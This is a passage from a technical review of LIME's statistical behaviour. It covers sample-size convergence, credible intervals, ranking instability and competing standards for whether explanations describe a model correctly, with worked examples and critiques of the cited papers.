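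*GLIME* remedies this by drawing each sample with a probability proportional to its old probability times its weight, then weighting all samples equally. For on/off features with the weight above, this version, called GLIME-Binomial, keeps each patch independently with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)).

Without a penalty, the limit is unchanged, because each sample contributes the same amount to the expected error as before. If the penalty grows in proportion to n, it has to be divided by the average weight to keep the limit the same. The package keeps the penalty at 1, so its effect disappears as n grows under either rule, but much sooner under the new one.

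In the tabular example with ten columns and a bandwidth of 0.67, 5,000 samples have a combined weight of only about 5. Under the new rule, LIME would choose the instance's bin in each column with probability 1/2 and otherwise one of the other three bins, which would raise the combined weight to 5,000. Even without a penalty, 5,000 weighted samples are only about as informative as 280 samples drawn under the new rule, assuming a similar misfit everywhere.

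*GLIME* says that its version converges exponentially faster than LIME, and supports this by comparing two bounds. Leaving out constants and the factor ln(4d/δ)/ε², where δ is the allowed probability of failure, they are:

| Method | Sufficient samples | For d = 20, σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, main text | d⁹ · 2^(8d) · e^(8/σ²) | 3 × 10¹¹⁵ |
| LIME, appendix | d⁵ · 2^(4d) · e^(4/σ²) | 2 × 10⁵⁸ |
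| GLIME-Binomial | d⁵ · e^(4/σ²) | 2 × 10³⁴ |

The appendix proves a much smaller bound for LIME than the main text states. More importantly, comparing two sufficient sample sizes can't show which method is faster, since either method may need far fewer samples. The direct argument about tiny weights is better, but it depends on the penalty. With 20 patches and σ = 0.25, LIME draws a sample missing only a particular patch about once in a million times, compared with once in nine million for GLIME-Binomial. Without a penalty, LIME would therefore collect this information sooner.

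In the experiments, GLIME-Binomial and a version with Gaussian noise gave stable explanations with only 200 to 400 samples at σ = 0.25. At 256 samples, the Jaccard index was 0.98 for GLIME-Binomial and 0.89 for the Gaussian version. The Gaussian version targets the average gradient instead of LIME's own target, so only the GLIME-Binomial result shows how much faster a run can approach LIME's target.

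But its result at σ = 0.25 is hard to interpret. By the published formula, the rule has about a one in nine million chance of removing each patch. In 400 samples of an image with 60 patches, it would almost certainly remove nothing, so the runs would agree without measuring the effect of any patch. The index rises from 0.95 at 128 samples to 0.998 at 1,024, which doesn't quite fit this explanation, so the code may sample differently from the formula. At σ = 0.5, where the rule removes about 2% of patches, the index was only 0.69 with 256 samples and 0.77 with 1,024.

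### An interval around each coefficient

A user can also keep LIME's sampling and report how uncertain the coefficients are. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, developed BayesLIME, which is distinct from BayLIME. It treats each output of the model as the surrogate's prediction plus a random error:

f(x) = φ·z + e, where e has mean 0 and variance σ²/π.

Here φ is the vector of coefficients, σ² is an unknown error variance (not a bandwidth), and e is the surrogate's misfit. BayesLIME starts from a prior over φ and σ², updates it with the samples, and reports a 95% credible interval for each coefficient, a range that contains the coefficient with 95% probability under these assumptions. With the prior that Slack and colleagues chose, the centre of each interval equals LIME's usual coefficient with a penalty of 1, so BayesLIME adds information about uncertainty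 without changing the estimate.

To test the intervals, Slack and colleagues computed them from 100 samples and checked how often they contained the coefficient from a run of 10,000, which should happen 95% of the time. The rate was 95.5% on the COMPAS reoffending data, 96.9% on German credit data, between 95.2% and 97.2% on handwritten digits, and between 91.4% and 94.8% on photographs. These are good results for such a small sample, but they show only how close a run comes to LIME's own limit. Slack and colleagues define the "true" importance as the best linear fit, so the intervals would be just as accurate even if that limit were misleading.

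As n grows, the intervals shrink to zero while the estimated error settles at the surrogate's remaining misfit. Users who check both the interval and the error can therefore tell a noisy coefficient from a precise coefficient of a poorly fitting surrogate.

BayesLIME's intervals can be too narrow at small bandwidths. The method assumes that the misfit is larger for samples with less weight. If the misfit is about the same size everywhere, the intervals don't account for the information lost to uneven weights. In the ten-column table with a bandwidth of 0.67, they would then be about four times too narrow, even with enough samples to make the penalty negligible. CSI, an early stability index, has the same fault. At the default bandwidths, the weights are even enough that this hardly matters.

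BayesLIME can also estimate how many samples a run needs. After a small pilot run, it computes

total samples = 4s² / (π̄ · (W/1.96)²),

where s² is the weighted average squared misfit, π̄ is the average weight and W is the desired precision at 95% confidence. The 4 is 1/(q(1 − q)) for features that are on half the time, as in the rule of thumb. For equal weights, a misfit of 0.2 and a precision of ±0.02, the total is about 1,500. Slack and colleagues describe W as the width of the interval, but in the formula it is half the width. A full width of W would take four times as many samples.

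On images of the digit 4, the estimates ranged from 200 to 5,000 samples at the lowest level of precision tested and from 200 to 20,000 at higher ones. A single default sample size therefore wastes queries on some images and leaves the explanations of others noisy.

Slack and colleagues also proposed focused sampling, which favours perturbed samples for which the surrogate's predictions are most uncertain. On photographs of French bulldogs, their measure of fit stabilised within a couple of hundred queries, compared with more than 1,000 for random sampling. Focused sampling could in principle change the limit because it changes the sampling rule. However, the preference fades as data accumulate, because the predictions become about equally uncertain for every sample, and the researchers found no sign of convergence to a different explanation.

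"Reliable Post hoc Explanations: Modeling Uncertainty in Explainability" (2021) reports that BayesLIME and its version of Kernel SHAP are on average 53% more stable than the originals. Since BayesLIME and LIME give the same coefficients for the same samples, any gain must come from focused sampling, not from the intervals. The paper measures stability with Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's ratio, which divides the change in explanation between neighbouring inputs by the distance between them. This mixes sampling noise with real differences between the inputs.

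### Rankings that never settle

The convergence theorems concern the coefficients, but the package shows a ranked list, and a ranking can keep changing after the coefficients have settled.

For f = z₁z₂, both coefficients have the same limit. In any run, noise pushes one of them slightly above the other, and by symmetry each is equally likely to come first. More samples make the difference smaller but don't make the order any more predictable. A model with a slight preference, f = z₁z₂ + 0.01z₁, behaves differently. With equal weights and features that are on half the time, its limit coefficients are 0.51 and 0.50. The approximate chance that a run ranks z₂ first is:

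| Samples | f = z₁z₂ | f = z₁z₂ + 0.01z₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 33% |
| 5,000 | 50% | 16% |
| 20,000 | 50% | 2% |
| 100,000 | 50% | below 0.001% |

The required number of samples grows with the inverse square of the gap between the coefficients. A gap of 0.001 needs a hundred times as many samples as a gap of 0.01, and no number of samples can resolve an exact tie.

Ties matter even more at the cut-off. For the model that outputs the share of a text's 30 words left in a sample, all the words have the same limit coefficient, but the package shows only ten of them. The penalty is the only source of noise, and the tiny differences it creates between the coefficients decide which ten words appear. Chance therefore determines whether a word is shown with a coefficient of about 0.08 after the refit or left out.

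How well the scores separate the features depends on the explanation method. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) measures how reliably a method's scores rank the features. On random forests and support vector machines, LIME did better than random scores and DiCE, a method based on counterfactual examples, but generally worse than SHAP. The paper presents this comparison to demonstrate its measure, not to determine which method is best.

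### Testing before stopping

In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) tried to choose the number of samples so that another run would select the same features. Their method, Stabilized-LIME, is unrelated to the 2022 method of the same name.

They began with a random forest of 500 trees that classifies breast tumours from 30 features. They ran LIME 100 times on one patient, with 1,000 samples per run, using the Lasso to select five features each time. Only three features appeared in every run. The experiment shows how the selected features can vary near a cut-off, but it exaggerates the instability of the default package, which draws 5,000 samples for tables and doesn't select features with the Lasso.

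S-LIME builds the list one feature at a time. At each step, the Lasso procedure picks the feature most strongly correlated with the part of the output that the surrogate doesn't yet explain. S-LIME adds a test to this choice:

1. Compute the correlations ĉ₁ and ĉ₂ of the two leading candidates.
2. Use the central limit theorem, by which averages of many samples are approximately normal, to estimate how much the gap ĉ₁ − ĉ₂ would vary in another run. If V/n is the estimated variance of the gap, the difference between the gaps in two runs has variance 2V/n.
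3. Accept the leading feature if ĉ₁ − ĉ₂ > Z·√(2V/n), where Z is the normal cut-off for the chosen confidence level (1.645 for 95%).
4. Otherwise, increase the number of samples to the level at which a gap of this size would pass, and start again. If the gap is half as large as required, this means four times as many samples.

For an exact tie, the required number of samples would keep growing, so the user sets a maximum. Once S-LIME reaches that maximum, it makes the remaining choices without testing.

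With a maximum of 10,000 samples, S-LIME selected the same top four features in all 20 runs on one breast-cancer patient. The Jaccard index for the top five was 0.85, compared with 0.59 for LIME with 1,000 samples. The runs disagreed only about two features with nearly equal influence. The gain was smaller over 50 patients, where the index for the top five rose from 0.80 to 0.84.

A recurrent network that predicts sepsis was a harder case. It takes 25 measurements over 24 hours, which LIME treats as 600 separate features. Over 50 patients, the index for the top five features was 0.34 with LIME and 0.99 with S-LIME, which could draw up to 100,000 samples. Much of the improvement presumably comes from the extra samples, but Zhou and colleagues don't report how LIME does with the same number. S-LIME adds a way to decide when more samples are necessary.

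Feature selection can be noisy even when the final fit is not. Zhou and colleagues explained the linear model x₁ + 0.75x₂ + 0.7x₃, using the input values themselves as the surrogate's features. An ordinary least-squares fit with all three features would recover these slopes exactly in every run. But with 1,000 samples, the Lasso picked x₃ before x₂ about 20% of the time. When the Lasso selects between x₂ and x₃, part of the effect of x₁ is still unexplained and adds noise to the comparison.

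However, the test doesn't guarantee the whole list. Each step compares only the two leading candidates, and a list of five needs five tests. S-LIME also tries again after every failure, which makes a pass by chance more likely.

### Guarantees for the top features

In *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) offer two guarantees that cover more than one comparison. Their ranking procedure finds a number K such that the order of the top K features is correct with probability at least 1 − α. Their set procedure takes K from the user and tests whether the top K features are the right ones, in any order.

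The ranking procedure compares the highest score with all the others and adjusts for its having been selected as the highest. If the runner-up is the hardest to rule out, this becomes the familiar test of whether the gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors of the difference, for α = 0.05. The procedure then tests each next score in turn and stops at the first failure. For example, if three scores are 0.30, 0.27 and 0.26, each with a standard error of 0.01, the first gap of 0.03 is about 2.1 standard errors of the difference, so the first rank passes. The second gap of 0.01 is only 0.7 standard errors, so the procedure reports K = 1.

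The proof assumes that the scores are independent, normally distributed and unbiased, with known variances. The coefficients of a LIME run are all estimated from the same samples, so they may not be independent, and they are only approximately normal.

Goldwasser and Hooker tested the procedures after the fact on two ways of estimating Shapley values, using five datasets, 30 inputs from each and 50 runs per input. The error rate never exceeded α, but the guarantee often covered very little. On German credit data with α = 0.05, the ranking procedure couldn't confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs.

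For LIME, they adapted S-LIME. To account for K separate selections, they ran each test at the stricter level α/K and kept sampling until every rank passed or the budget ran out. With α = 0.1, the highest error rate for any input was 6% for the top two features. For the top five, it was 0% on three datasets. On the other two, census income and a breast-cancer dataset, the procedure couldn't confirm all five ranks, even at α = 0.2.

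## Whether the limit describes the model correctly, 2023–2026

With enough samples, LIME's coefficients come very close to the limit explanation. Whether that explanation is correct depends on the standard used, and researchers have tested LIME against several, some of which contradict each other.

### Features unrelated to the target

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) judge explanations by the data. Under their definition, a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the target, the quantity the model is trained to predict. A suppressor variable, such as the noise-only sensor described earlier, has no such association but still improves the predictions.

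In their example, the target z is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The two features are x₁ = z + η₁ and x₂ = η₂, where η₁ and η₂ are Gaussian noise with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. On its own, x₂ predicts the target no better than a coin toss. But it reveals part of the noise in x₁, so the best classifier subtracts a multiple of it. Up to a constant factor, that classifier uses the sign of

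f(x) = x₁ − (c·s₁/s₂)·x₂.

For c = 0.8, s₁² = 0.8 and s₂² = 0.5, the weights on x₁ and x₂ are 1 and −1.01. The best classifier using x₁ alone is right 87% of the time, and adding x₂ raises this to 97%. If x₁ is noisier, the weight on the suppressor, x₂, can be more than twice as large in magnitude as the weight on the informative feature, x₁.

LIME gives x₂ a nonzero coefficient because f uses it. Wilming and colleagues infer this from the January 2020 theorem, which they read as saying that LIME's coefficients are proportional to the weights of f. The multiplier actually differs from feature to feature, but x₂'s coefficient is still nonzero under the default settings. In a Gaussian column with quartile bins, the coefficient is the slope times about 1.7 standard deviations in the outer bins and 0.43 in the inner ones, with a minus sign below the mean, so it is never zero for a feature that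 f uses.

No choice of bandwidth can fix this, because LIME samples each column separately and so ignores the correlation that makes x₂ a suppressor. A second dataset could have the same values in each column but no correlation between the columns, with the sign of f as its target. In that dataset x₂ is associated with the target, yet LIME's explanation of f is the same for both datasets.

The methods that pass the test all use the joint distribution of the data. One of them, Pattern, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. For x₂ this covariance is c·s₁·s₂ − (c·s₁/s₂)·s₂² = 0. Shapley values, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations all fail. Removing a feature and measuring how much the predictions worsen, a check researchers often use to compare explanation methods, also fails.

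But, as with the sensors, the model does use x₂, so an explanation of the model that gave it zero would be wrong. Wilming and colleagues respond that people who hear that a feature is important usually assume it has something to do with the target. That is a good reason to warn users, but it doesn't make the coefficient a false description of f.

Under their standard, a method must not assign importance to features that have no association with the target, but it doesn't have to assign importance to features that do, so a method that always returns zero would pass. They acknowledge that real suppressors usually have some association with the target, and that their correct importance is then unclear.

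### Correcting the surrogate with training data

PatternLocal, the remedy of Gjølbye and colleagues, extends Pattern to local explanations of nonlinear models. It takes a surrogate from LIME or a similar method, weights the training data by closeness to the instance, and scores each feature by

(weighted covariance of the feature and the surrogate's output) / (weighted variance of that output + a penalty).

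One example uses two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, and a disturbance d. The model's inputs are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and its task is to predict whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. The product (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) equals s₁s₂, so its sign gives the answer. The product's slopes in x₁, x₂ and x₃ are s₂, s₁ and s₁ − s₂, so a local linear surrogate usually gives x₃ a nonzero coefficient. Yet x₃ has zero covariance with the surrogate's output, because the covariance is the variance of d times s₂ − s₁ + (s₁ − s₂).

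The paper states this result for any weights that depend only on distance from the instance, but its proof uses covariances from the unweighted data. Weighting changes them. Return to the two sensors, with x₁ = s + e, x₂ = e and f = x₁ − x₂. Let s and e be independent standard Gaussians, and use Gaussian weights of width h with no penalty. PatternLocal's score for x₂ is then −1/(1 + h²) times its score for x₁:

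| Width h | Score of x₂ relative to x₁ |
|---|---|
| unlimited | 0 |
| 3 | −0.10 |
| 1 | −0.50 |
| 0.5 | −0.80 |
| approaching 0 | −1 |

The last row is the ratio of the slopes of f, which LIME would give without bins. The correction therefore works only if the neighbourhood is wide, and it disappears as the neighbourhood shrinks.

Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on images in which they had placed the informative pixels themselves. One benchmark hides small block shapes in noise, and PatternLocal located the shapes better than the other methods in most of the nonlinear tasks. The exception was a task with moving, rotating shapes in correlated noise, where two edge-detection filters did about as well or better. These filters never query the model, so a method can score well on this benchmark without describing the model.

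The second benchmark consists of brain scans with artificial lesions. The distance in this table measures how far the highlighted importance would have to move to match the lesions, so lower is better:

| Method | Distance, all regions | Distance, top regions only | Importance outside lesions, top regions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 98% |
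| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 54% |

PatternLocal barely improves on LIME when the comparison includes all regions. It does much better when the comparison includes only regions with scores above 0.9, although most of the importance it assigns still falls outside the lesions. Gjølbye and colleagues consider the second comparison more realistic because people look mainly at the highest-scoring regions.

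The settings of each adjustable method were also tuned on validation images with known right answers. PatternLocal had four settings to tune and LIME had one. A user with real scans has no known answers to tune against, so they would probably get worse results.

### Features the model ignores near the instance

Amoukou and Brunel use a standard that concerns the model more directly. It requires zero attribution for any feature that doesn't influence the output and is statistically independent of the features that do. They assume that all features are independent, so the second condition always holds.

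Their test case is the switching function that uses x₁ and x₂ when x₆ is zero or negative, and x₃ and x₄ when it is positive. At an instance with negative x₆, they want x₃ to receive zero attribution. They prove that its Shapley value is instead proportional to a₃(x₃ − E[x₃]) times the probability that x₆ is positive. The constant of proportionality is one half, because x₃ is added before x₆ in half of all orders, when x₆ can still vary. They extend the proof to all functions that are linear within each of a set of boxes.

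They prove no such theorem for LIME and rely on their experiment with a₃ = 0, which can't establish the point. The point follows from the tabular formula when a₃ is nonzero, unless the bins happen to cancel the coefficient.

LIME without bins behaves similarly. For C-LIME, which adds Gaussian noise of width σ to the instance, the limit coefficient of x₃ is a₃ times the probability that a sample has positive x₆. If x₆ is −1 at the instance, that probability is 31% for σ = 2, 16% for σ = 1 and 2% for σ = 0.5. Users can make this unwanted coefficient as small as they like by narrowing the noise. Default tabular LIME gives them less control because its bandwidth doesn't limit how far a feature moves, as the alignment artefacts also show.

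Whether crediting x₃ is an error depends on what "near the instance" means. If x₆ is −0.01, a tiny increase in x₆ makes the model depend on x₃, and C-LIME gives x₃ about half its full coefficient. Amoukou and Brunel's standard requires exactly zero there and the full coefficient as soon as x₆ becomes positive. An explanation that met this standard would jump at the boundary, and others criticise LIME for this kind of input instability.

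The standard also conflicts with that of Wilming and colleagues. Amoukou and Brunel's own method, R-LOCO, divides the data into regions and measures how much worse the best predictions in each region become without a given feature. In the suppressor example, with a single region, removing x₂ lowers accuracy from 97% to 87%. R-LOCO would therefore give x₂ a clearly positive score, whereas Wilming and colleagues require a score of zero.

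### Reproducing the prediction

In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) require the surrogate to return exactly f(ξ) at the instance and limit an explanation to at most k nonzero coefficients. The first requirement, which they call anchoring, amounts to completeness with the intercept as the baseline. All features are binary, coded as −1 and 1, so LIME's bins cause no problem here.

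They judge an explanation with coefficients w by its relevance error:

R(w) = E[ ¼(f(z) − f(ξ))² | w·z = w·ξ ].

The average covers only samples z to which the surrogate gives the same value as to the instance. For a classifier with outputs −1 and 1, R(w) is the probability that f puts such a sample in a different class from the instance. Suppose an explanation of an approved loan lists only a high income and a low debt ratio. If the model would refuse 2% of the applicants who share both, the relevance error is 0.02.

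Koriche and colleagues prove that, for neural networks, it is NP^PP-hard to decide whether any explanation with at most k coefficients reaches a given relevance error. The NP part is the search through possible sets of features, and the PP part is counting outcomes over exponentially many inputs for each set. The proof starts from a known problem of this type, which is to decide whether some values for the first few variables of a logical formula make it true for most values of the rest, and translates it into an explanation problem. The result concerns the worst case and exact answers, so it doesn't rule out good approximations.

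Their own methods minimise an easier quantity, the fidelity error, which is the average of ¼(w·z − f(z))² over all samples. If the surrogate is anchored, it equals f(ξ) on every sample that counts towards the relevance error, so the two errors agree on those samples. If each feature keeps its value with probability q, these samples make up at least a fraction q^k of all samples. The relevance error is therefore at most the fidelity error divided by q^k. With k = 5 and q = 0.73, the values in the main experiments, this bound is 4.8 times the fidelity error.

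The experiments covered neural networks on 16 datasets, with ten instances from each and 5,000 samples per explanation. LIME missed the anchoring condition in all 160 cases. On a scale from −1 to 1, its average gap ranged from 0.03 to 0.78, depending on the dataset. This table compares LIME with the exact version of the new method on four of the datasets:

| Dataset | Fidelity error, anchored | Fidelity error, LIME | Relevance error, anchored | Relevance error, LIME |
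|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit approval | 0.107 | 0.108 | 0.007 | 0.043 |
| Adult income | 0.152 | 0.144 | 0.094 | 0.136 |
| Nomao | 0.227 | 0.190 | 0.225 | 0.405 |
| California housing | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.022 |

LIME often fits the neighbourhood better on average because its fit doesn't have to pass through f(ξ). But its relevance error was higher on 15 of the 16 datasets and tied on the other. On the four datasets where Koriche and colleagues varied the sample size, both of their methods did better with 100 samples than LIME did with 100,000. The gap must therefore come mainly from what LIME estimates, not from sampling noise.

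The missing anchor can't be the direct cause of the gap, although Koriche and colleagues attribute the gap to it. Their framework admits only anchored explanations, so it excludes LIME's unanchored ones by definition. A user can anchor the surrogate by changing its intercept until it returns f(ξ). This changes w·z and w·ξ by the same amount, so the relevance error is unchanged.

The more likely cause is the choice of features. Unless some coefficients cancel, w·z equals w·ξ only when z matches the instance on every listed feature, so the relevance error depends only on which features the explanation lists.

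For example, suppose a committee chair has two votes and three members have one each. The chair votes no and the members vote yes, so a motion passes by three votes to two. An explanation may name two people, and in the samples each person changes sides with probability 27%. With equally weighted samples, LIME's limit coefficients for the motion passing are −0.59 for the chair and 0.41 for each member, so LIME names the chair and one member. If those two keep their positions, the motion passes in 53% of samples, so the relevance error is 0.47. The anchored fit names two members. If they keep their positions, the motion passes in 80% of samples and the error is 0.20.

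LIME correctly reports that the chair has the most influence in this neighbourhood. But the relevance error measures how well the listed facts guarantee the outcome, and the chair's opposition does nothing to guarantee that the motion passes. A user who wants a short list of sufficient reasons should prefer the anchored explanation, but a user who wants to know what pushes the output up or down has less reason to.

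### An impossibility theorem and whether it covers LIME

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a user can infer from an attribution how the model responds to small changes in one feature. For instance, an applicant may want to know whether a higher income would raise or lower the predicted chance of approval.

The theorem concerns methods that are linear and satisfy completeness, with the average of f over a baseline distribution as the baseline. A method is linear in this sense if, whenever f is a sum of one-feature functions, it gives each feature the attribution it would give that feature for its own function alone.

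Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to include simple piecewise linear functions, and that the baseline includes values outside the small interval of interest. Now take any two candidate behaviours of f on that interval, such as rising and falling, and any rule that chooses between them from the attribution alone. Define the rule's sensitivity and specificity as its success rates on the worst model of each kind. Then

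specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

which is no better than ignoring the attribution and guessing.

The proof is easiest to follow with one feature. By completeness, the attribution equals f(ξ) minus the average of f. We can give that average any value by changing f away from the instance ξ while leaving it unchanged nearby. A model that rises near ξ can therefore have the same attribution as one that falls there.

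The theorem doesn't cover LIME. The limit of default tabular LIME is linear in this sense because, when the model is additive, each coefficient depends only on the function for its own column. But the limit isn't complete, because the surrogate has the same value throughout a cell of bins. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore class LIME as a local method and test it only by experiment.

Default tabular LIME nevertheless fails in the same way. Suppose a column is spread evenly from −10 to 10 with four bins, and the instance is at 2.5, in the middle of the bin from 0 to 5. Two models depend only on this column and agree everywhere except between 2 and 3, where one rises from 0 to 1 and the other falls from 1 to 0. Both have the same average inside the bin and the same average outside it, so their limit explanations are identical at every bandwidth, and the user can't tell from the coefficient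 whether to raise or lower the feature.

C-LIME can distinguish these two models if its noise is narrow enough, because one slope is positive and the other negative. Distant inputs also have little effect on its coefficient. If f stays between 0 and 1, changing f only where the feature is more than 3σ from the instance moves the coefficient by at most about 0.009/σ, while a jump from 0 to 1 at the instance gives a coefficient of 0.40/σ. The limit of either version also depends on f's outputs for unrealistic combinations of values, which need not match its behaviour on real data.

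Bilodeau and colleagues tested a version of LIME that resembled C-LIME, with 100 Gaussian samples around each instance and a penalty of 1. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested how well explanation methods could tell whether raising a feature increases the output more than lowering it, and whether the output is sensitive to the feature at all. Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. On some of the tabular datasets, LIME, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did much better than guessing.

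On images, every method performed close to chance. LIME was unlikely to do well because each pixel was a separate feature, and 100 samples are far too few to estimate a coefficient for each of the 784 pixels in even the small images of handwritten digits. But the plain gradient, which needs no sampling, did no better, so sampling noise can't fully explain the poor results.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users with a specific question query the model directly. For example, a user might want to know whether changing any of ten features by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. Assuming the output never changes faster than the inputs, they calculate that about 20,000 queries, four times LIME's default for tabular data, would detect such a sensitivity more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.
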